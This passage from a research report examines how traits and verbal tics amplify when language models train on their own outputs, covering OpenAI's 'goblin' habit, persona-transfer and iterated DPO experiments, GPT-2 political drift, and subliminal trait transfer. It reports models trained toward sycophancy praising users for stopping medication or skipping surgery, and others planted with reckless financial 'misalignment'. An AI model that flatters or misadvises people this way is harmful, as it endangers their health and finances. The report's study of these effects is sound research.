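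A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog reports that training on demonstrations of good behaviour was often not enough. Anthropic got better results when Claude also explained why some actions were better than others, or when the training text described Claude's overall character in more detail. Documents about Claude's constitution also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave admirably. Anthropic calls the quality and diversity of the data crucial. Greater variety should also help preserve rare expressions, but Anthropic measured alignment, not verbal habits.

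### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a much more detailed account of an exaggerated habit. The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

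With GPT-5.4, the increase was much larger, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one had a prompt that told the model to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

Goblin mentions also rose under other playful personalities. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reported the figures in OpenAI's chart, which compared GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. Mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, to about 40 times their earlier level, by 737% under Quirky, and by 265% under Friendly. They fell under Efficient and Professional.

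OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words.

The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, so it did not directly explain why goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI therefore tracked the words during training, with and without that prompt. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

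OpenAI then searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the next model, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

From this evidence, OpenAI described a feedback loop in which a reward for playfulness favours some answers that happen to contain a distinctive word. The model then uses the word more often, its answers become fine-tuning data, and training on that data makes the word even more common.

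OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports.

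As a temporary remedy, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins and similar creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's "The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us".

### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

OpenAI measured the reward's bias directly, and the size of the imbalance across datasets makes chance an unlikely explanation. But the audit does not show why the reward favoured those outputs, because it compared answers to the same task without controlling for playfulness. The reward may have favoured the word itself or a playful style that often included it. The word's rate could keep rising in the first case, but in the second it should level off near the word's share among the most playful answers. The 76.2% figure is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the advantage was in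 each one.

OpenAI also found that goblin mentions rose in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt, but equal proportional increases can hide a large difference in absolute rates. Suppose the share of Nerdy answers with a goblin rose from 2% to 20%. If the rate elsewhere was 78 times lower, the same tenfold increase would take it from about 0.03% to 0.26%. The habit spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, but it remained concentrated in the Nerdy personality, where it had been rewarded.

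It is reasonable to infer that the habit transferred from Nerdy training, but another reward that favoured playful writing in general could have produced a similar rise without the prompt. The uneven increases across personalities in released models would fit either explanation, since playful prompts make both the transferred habit and a general tendency towards playfulness more likely to appear.

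The effect of reusing the model's outputs is even less certain. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained creature words, and the model used them more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality. The feedback loop would produce this increase. But reinforcement learning can also spread a habit without reusing outputs, and GPT-5.5 may have been trained with the same biased reward before OpenAI removed it. OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the creature words in the fine-tuning data to separate these explanations, and it reports no such experiment.

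The drop in goblin mentions after March is weak evidence about the cause, because removing a personality responsible for two thirds of them would reduce the total by about that much even if the model stayed the same. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained from the start with the corrected reward and filtered data.

Selection by a biased scorer fits the goblin case better than the other mechanisms in this report, because reinforcement learning strengthens high-scoring outputs in much the same way as repeated selection. Low temperature is an unlikely cause, since it strengthens a model's most probable expressions, and a goblin is rarely the most probable metaphor. OpenAI does not say whether the reward came from a version of the same model, so the case is not clear evidence of self-filtering.

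In a small outside test, *goblin mode 24 hours later* asked each of five GPT models ten times what it would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and the later models never did. In a separate test, when asked to pick a single word beginning with g, GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 not at all.

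These results are consistent with OpenAI's figures. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, ten samples will contain none about 90% of the time, but regular users would soon notice. The results also show that a habit can be strong in one kind of request and absent from another, so it is easy to miss in a quick check with a few obvious prompts.

### Goblins in a controlled experiment

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, started from the goblin case in an experiment on how habits spread. They had a language model answer ordinary user messages, always using the word "goblin", and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on the answers. They trained each copy of a model under one of 15 system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message), then tested it under the other prompts too. They repeated this with three other behaviours, including sycophancy,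 which gave 120 trained models.

The researchers expected a habit to spread further if the training prompt produced a character close to the model's usual assistant. They measured closeness by averaging the model's internal activity over 10,000 web texts under each prompt and comparing it with the average under the default prompt. The more a prompt's character differed from the default, the more the learned behaviour stayed with that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

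In the goblin runs, the habit spread almost everywhere when the models trained under "You are a helpful assistant". When a model trained under a prompt for a playful mentor, goblins were about 62 percentage points more common under that prompt than under the others. This fits the strong concentration of goblins in OpenAI's Nerdy personality, which the playful mentor resembles. The result suggests that a habit learned under an unusual persona need not spread far by itself.

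Earlier training can change how far a trait spreads beyond the prompt it was trained under. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblin answers under the default prompt, then trained it to be sycophantic under other prompts. The gap between sycophancy under the training prompt and elsewhere was 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 in a model that had skipped the goblin stage. Training under the default prompt had also moved the other characters closer to the default. If the creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data appeared in ordinary answers, that data could therefore have made later training under one personality more likely to affect the others, as well as teaching the model the words directly.

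Zhao and colleagues also contained the habit with a method they call *replay*, which mixes the goblin examples with answers the original model wrote under the default prompt. The table shows how often the models mentioned goblins after training under "You are a helpful assistant".

| Model | Method | Under the training prompt | Average under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.0% | 39.4% |
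| Qwen3-4B | With replay | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With replay | 64.7% | 5.4% |

Replay kept the habit from spreading but did not weaken it where the model had learned it. A developer could use replay to keep a playful personality out of ordinary answers, but would still need to correct the reward to stop the model from overusing a word when it adopts that personality.

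The experiment differs from OpenAI's case in two ways. The goblin models learned from examples that deliberately included the word, while ChatGPT learned through a reward that favoured it. Zhao and colleagues also never trained a goblin model on its own goblin-filled answers, so the experiment shows how a habit can move between prompts but not how much reusing outputs amplifies it.

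## Do traits grow when models are repeatedly trained on their own outputs?

To test whether a trait compounds, researchers have to train a model on its own text, have the trained model write the next batch, and repeat this many times. Roe and colleagues did this with seven traits and evaluated more than 1,000 models, the broadest test so far. Traits mostly stayed level or faded when models were trained only to imitate their predecessors' text. They grew reliably only when DPO repeatedly trained the same model to prefer its latest outputs over the original model's.

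### Seven planted traits

The traits were a mystical, effusive tone called "bliss", superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, and "misalignment", which the models learned from examples of reckless financial advice. A typical "lucky" answer to a user who is short of time is to "focus on the one task that glows".

Roe and colleagues first made a seed model by fine-tuning an initial model on a few examples of a trait, which other language models had written. They looked for the smallest number of examples that pushed the trait score past each of 5, 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100, so that the runs would start from different levels. These numbers were often small. For sycophancy, 2 examples were enough to pass 5, and 18 were enough to pass 80.

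In each later cycle, the current model wrote new text and the next model trained on it. There were three versions of this loop:

- In the SFT version, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model answered messages about everyday dilemmas.
- In the document version, four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters wrote free-form texts from neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition".
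- In the DPO version, the small Qwen3 model learned from pairs of answers.

In the main SFT and document runs, every new model started from the same initial model, so the trait could pass from one model to the next only through the training text.

Each model's score for a trait came from twelve test questions. The 15-point threshold for amplification misses slow growth, because a trait that gains 2 points per cycle has gained only 12 after six cycles. A run whose seed model starts above 85 cannot meet the threshold either.

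### Imitation mostly preserves a trait or loses it

A few SFT settings produced large growth, but almost identical ones did not. With 24 seed examples and 40 new answers per cycle, the lucky score rose to nearly the maximum, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle.

Chance has a large effect in such small batches. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a batch of 30 will typically be off by about nine percentage points, and the next model learns from that batch. Larger batches removed most of the instability. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and in some runs the trait persisted for 20 cycles without growing. This is close to what the theory of neutral copying predicts.

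The document version gave similar results. Only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait. Five amplified bliss, five amplified pessimism about NVIDIA, and two amplified misalignment. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per cycle but not with 50. These cases were somewhat more robust than the SFT ones. Several still amplified the trait after the learning rate or batch size was changed, though the trait decayed in most of the changed runs.

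Roe and colleagues then reran SFT settings that had produced amplification, using new random seeds. Some reruns kept the original seed model and others retrained it.

| Trait | Reruns that amplified, same seed model | Reruns that amplified, retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness, restarting each cycle | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continuing from the last model | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
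| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The single success in the last column may understate how often amplification happens. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples moved the seed model from the 5-point level to the 40-point level. Because the result was so sensitive to the number of examples, a retrained seed model often never acquired the trait, leaving later cycles nothing to amplify. The reruns with the original seed model are a fairer test of the loop itself. About a quarter of them amplified the trait, including more than half of those for hopelessness. But these settings had already amplified once, so the rate for settings in general is much lower.

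Imitation rarely strengthens a trait because, according to Roe and colleagues, some of the trait is usually lost in each cycle. A new model that starts without the trait has to learn it from a limited set of texts, and it usually picks up a little less than its predecessor had. If each model recovers 80% of its predecessor's trait, only 26% of the original remains after six cycles, compared with 94% if each recovers 99%. Any selection for the trait would have to make up this loss before the trait could grow. At 80% recovery, that means strengthening the trait by a quarter in every cycle.

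### Preference training that builds on the last model

In each cycle of the DPO loop, by contrast, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Training continued from the latest model, so changes to its weights could accumulate. Roe and colleagues meant this to imitate a developer who keeps updating an assistant while users keep preferring the newest version.

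Under this arrangement, lucky and bliss grew strongly across a wide range of settings, and some runs levelled off at an extreme form of the trait. Contempt for humanity grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. The traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two generations back instead of the initial model, so DPO could extend even a slight difference between two recent versions.

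The setup assumed that the newer answer always won, so no judge compared the answers. Roe and colleagues acknowledge that real users might stop preferring the newest version once its cheerfulness became tiresome. The experiment therefore shows what happens under a preference that never weakens, much like the strict scorer in the earlier best-of-n examples.

A simpler experiment shows how far DPO can overshoot its training examples. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on answers with a fixed number of bold section headings and counted the headings it then produced. The model averaged 5.9 headings before training.

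| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

The model trained with DPO to prefer three headings to two made almost every word a heading, although no example had more than three. The training taught it that more headings are better without setting a limit. Similarly, if the chosen answers in a persona dataset are slightly more effusive than the rejected ones, the trained model could become far more effusive than the chosen answers.

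In the SFT rows, training on answers with two or three headings brought the model close to those numbers, but training on nine took it to almost 25. Imperfect imitation can evidently overshoot the frequency in the data as well as fall short of it. One possible reason is that each heading in an answer makes another more likely, so a model that has learned to add headings often keeps adding them.

### Restarting or continuing from the last model

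When Roe and colleagues restarted DPO from the initial model in every cycle, the traits mostly stopped growing. They conclude that amplification probably comes from continual training after pretraining, and they suggest limiting how many DPO cycles build on one another.

The DPO formula helps to explain this result, but it also shows that restarting is not a guarantee. If training minimised the loss completely on unlimited pairs, the new model would be

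P_new(y) ∝ P_start(y) × [P_latest(y) / P_initial(y)]^(1/β)

P_start is the model the cycle starts from and also the frozen reference copy. The expression in brackets measures how much more likely the latest model is than the initial one to write the answer y, and a small β magnifies this difference. Suppose a trait appears in 10% of the initial model's answers and 12% of the latest model's. With β at 0.1, one fully trained cycle would raise it to 51% if training continued from the latest model and to 46% if it restarted from the initial one.

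The actual runs stopped far short of this limit because, in most of them, each cycle made a single pass over only 40 to 160 pairs. They are better approximated by assuming that each cycle moves the model a fixed distance from where it starts that cycle. If a cycle multiplies the trait's odds by 1.65, a model that continues from the previous cycle goes from 10% to 16%, 23%, 33%, 45%, 58% and 69% over six cycles, while one that restarts from the original model each time reaches 16% in every cycle.

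This matches the one restarted setup in which Roe and colleagues saw growth. They combined a constant learning rate with a large set of pairs, so each cycle moved the model further, and the scores stopped rising after the second cycle. The trait was also weak in the restarted runs. The first DPO cycle left the scores close to the initial model's, so these runs don't show how restarting affects a trait that is already strong.

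Traits grew reliably when each round of training continued from the last model and used a preference that always pointed the same way. Continuing from the last model is not enough by itself. Roe and colleagues found no amplification when they trained one model continually on documents it had written, without any preference pairs. In the SFT reruns for hopelessness, continuing amplified the trait no more often than restarting did.

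Restarting also protects less well against habits the starting model already has. Proskurina and colleagues compared the two approaches in their study of gender and occupation, which continued a model's pretraining on biographies and involved no selection. The table shows the results after five rounds, compared with a starting gender gap of 13.2 and a starting general-knowledge score of 42.1.

| Biographies in the training data | Each round starts from | Gender gap | General knowledge |
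|---|---|---|---|
| Completed from human-written openings | The last model | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Completed from human-written openings | The same starting model | 17.9 | 39.1 |
| Newly written | The last model | 13.5 | 24.6 |
| Newly written | The same starting model | 18.9 | 37.3 |

Restarting clearly preserved general knowledge, but the gender gap still grew. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting makes the growth weaker and less steady. This fits the results for biographies completed from human openings, but for newly written biographies the restarted model ended with the larger gap, probably because the model that wasn't restarted had deteriorated too much to recognise professions reliably. The gap also fluctuated by three or four points between rounds, so small differences between the runs mean little.

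The planted traits in Roe and colleagues' experiment were mostly weak in the initial model. Before training, the small Qwen3 model scored about 2 out of 100 for hopelessness, so each restart pulled the next model back towards almost none. A gender bias already in the starting model, however, returns with every restart, and the biased text adds to it. Guo and colleagues also restarted from the same base model in every generation, to separate the effect of the data from changes that build up in the weights. Their models still replaced irregular verbs with regular ones.

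If a developer plants a new trait and then trains by imitation on persona data, restarting from the same initial model each round should tend to weaken the trait. Restarting also brings back any phrase the initial model already favours, such as "What a fascinating question".

### What happens to the text as a trait grows

Trait growth often ruined the text. In the lucky SFT run that nearly reached the top of the scale, the answers were mostly strings of lucky emojis. The most hopeless models repeated "I'm sorry" or echoed the user's message. A judge can give such text a high trait score, but few people would call it an exaggerated personality.

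Roe and colleagues see this loss of coherence as a partial safeguard, because a developer would notice the damage. The safeguard is limited, because in their own sycophancy runs the amplified models kept writing fluent sentences while praising users for stopping their medication or using essential oils instead of having surgery. The praise also settled into a template, "You're not just X, you're Y".

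Continual DPO lowered the judge's coherence scores less, but sentences became much shorter by the fourth cycle. One blissful answer to a panicking user includes the lines "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." Each sentence makes sense, but the whole answer consists of fragments like these. Of everything in the experiment, this most resembles a verbal tic, though the researchers did not count how often it occurred.

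The branching factor rose in every DPO run in which the lucky trait grew, so this growth is hard to explain as collapse onto a single answer. The branching factor and coherence later fell sharply in three runs, all of which used a small β and many pairs per cycle, the settings that let the model change the most.

However, a model with a higher branching factor can still repeat the same rhythm or sentence pattern in every reply, even though its next word is harder to predict. DPO may also raise the branching factor without adding anything useful, because it can lower the probability of both answers in a pair and spread the lost probability over other texts.

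### Why GPT-2 drifted to the right

Wang and colleagues found much steadier growth in a single trait, the political slant of GPT-2. They first fine-tuned the model on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then rewrote every article by predicting it in blocks of 64 tokens, using a block of the original as the prompt each time. The rewritten articles became the training data for the next generation, and this continued for ten generations.

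A classifier labelled 46.8% of the articles as right-leaning before any fine-tuning and 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles. The right-leaning share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation and then levelled off. Centrist articles stayed at about 35%, so almost all of the increase came from a drop in left-leaning articles.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why this slant grew when most of Roe and colleagues' traits did not. GPT-2 already leaned to the right before the loop began. Wang and colleagues also generated text deterministically, with no randomness in the choice of each token. If they always took the most likely token, which is the extreme case of low-temperature sampling, this would strengthen a slant the model already had. They also trained for five passes over each dataset, and the rewritten articles were much longer than the short answers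 in the SFT loop.

The text also deteriorated badly. By the fourth generation, one article kept repeating that the president "is a man of action", and the classifier rated it over 99% likely to be right-leaning. By the tenth, much of the same article was "the president the president the president". The classifier was trained on real journalism, so its ratings of such text are doubtful. Part of the measured slant may only reflect which sentences the model happened to repeat.

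Wang and colleagues argue that bias can grow even after a developer prevents collapse, but their main experiment does not show this. When they kept 10% real articles in each round, or accumulated all the earlier data, the text stayed readable and the right-leaning share ended at about 42%, below where it began. Their evidence comes from another run, which started with only centrist articles. Keeping 10% real articles in that run prevented collapse, while the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. But those real articles were all centrist, so the model may just have been learning to match the articles it was trained on.

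In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), each generation started from a fresh pretrained model and was trained on generated political posts. The average slant also shifted, partly because the share of politically neutral content increased. The average can therefore shift even if the partisan text doesn't become more partisan.

### How much of the theory these experiments test

The results of Roe and colleagues do not contradict the mathematics of best-of-n or self-filtering, because their loops used neither. The models trained on the text they generated, with no scorer choosing among drafts. Without a scorer, the theory predicts no steady growth from selection, and the results of the large SFT runs are consistent with this.

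The evidence on low temperature is weaker. Roe and colleagues report a sampling temperature of 0.8 for the DPO runs but none for the SFT or document runs. A low temperature in the SFT loop would not have strengthened every trait anyway, because it favours what the model is already most likely to write. A trait that appears in a minority of answers could fade because of low temperature or lossy imitation, and we can't tell which from a trait score.

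Temperature probably had an unusual effect in the DPO runs, because both the chosen and the rejected answers came from models sampled at 0.8. If both models use a favourite phrase equally often, the data give DPO no signal to promote it. But the low temperature does enlarge differences between the models. For a single choice between options, sampling at temperature T changes the exponent in the DPO formula from 1/β to 1/(βT), which raises it from 10 to 12.5 when β is 0.1 and T is 0.8. So low temperature could make a new trait grow faster here without making an old stock phrase more common.

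The experiments also don't measure quite what a developer of persona data would want to know. The score covers broad moods and beliefs, averaged over 12 questions, so it would barely change if a single phrase became twice as common. All the training used *LoRA*, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original ones unchanged, and most runs used far fewer examples than the thousands in Open Character Training. Larger datasets made imitation more faithful in these experiments, which should help keep a trait from fading but also let a bias in selection accumulate.

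### Repeated rounds that do filter

Newer work combines repeated training with selection, but it mostly measures ability. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) trained several open models over multiple generations. Ordinary training loops polarised a model's competence rather than lowering it uniformly, so an average score could hide the change. The proposed remedy generates new examples around the model's failures, then selects among them taking into account the limits of what the model can do. Models improved more steadily with this method than with other ways of using synthetic data. A developer could try something similar with a persona by generating more examples of the expressions that are disappearing, though the study did not test this.

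*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop closer to self-filtering. The reward for an answer is the current model's log-probability for it, and the updated model supplies the reward in the next round. The earlier example in which a phrase went from 5% to 97% in four rounds used the same arrangement, with the newest model judging its own drafts. The analysis gives guarantees about improvement but does not track style.

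Selection can also have less predictable effects when several models learn from one another's text. Wei and colleagues cite work in which this exchange of data amplified, dampened or even reversed the effect of human selection. A developer who uses one model to write drafts and another to judge them, then trains both on the results, might therefore not see the steady growth that the theory predicts for a single model. Users can do some of the selecting too. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies loops in which a deployed model affects the data that comes back, for instance because people it serves badly send fewer requests.

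### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Filtering might also miss a trait that the text never mentions. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a preference from seemingly unrelated data. They told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. After they removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a student model on them, the student named cats as its favourite animal more often.

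If models readily picked up traits from data that doesn't show them, deleting every "fascinating question" from persona data would not be enough to remove the habit. But this effect seems fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and found that the effect depended on the rank of the LoRA training, which limits how complex a change the added weights can make. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights.

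The effect also depended on the system prompt. In a Qwen model that learned from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, mentions of wolves rose from 8.9% of answers to 50.4% when training and testing both used Qwen's default prompt and the most favourable rank. Without that prompt at test time, the figure was 12.9%. With a prompt that called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, it was 97.9%. Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

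Lowering the teacher's temperature had no consistent effect on how well preferences passed to the student. Cat preferences passed on best when the teacher always chose its most likely token, while eagle preferences passed on better at higher temperatures. Nief and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how much probability the teacher assigns to the particular digits that carry the preference. This kind of transfer probably poses little risk to a developer who trains all of a model's weights, but one who uses LoRA and keeps the same system prompt in every round has more reason to test for a trait after filtering obvious signs of it out of the data.
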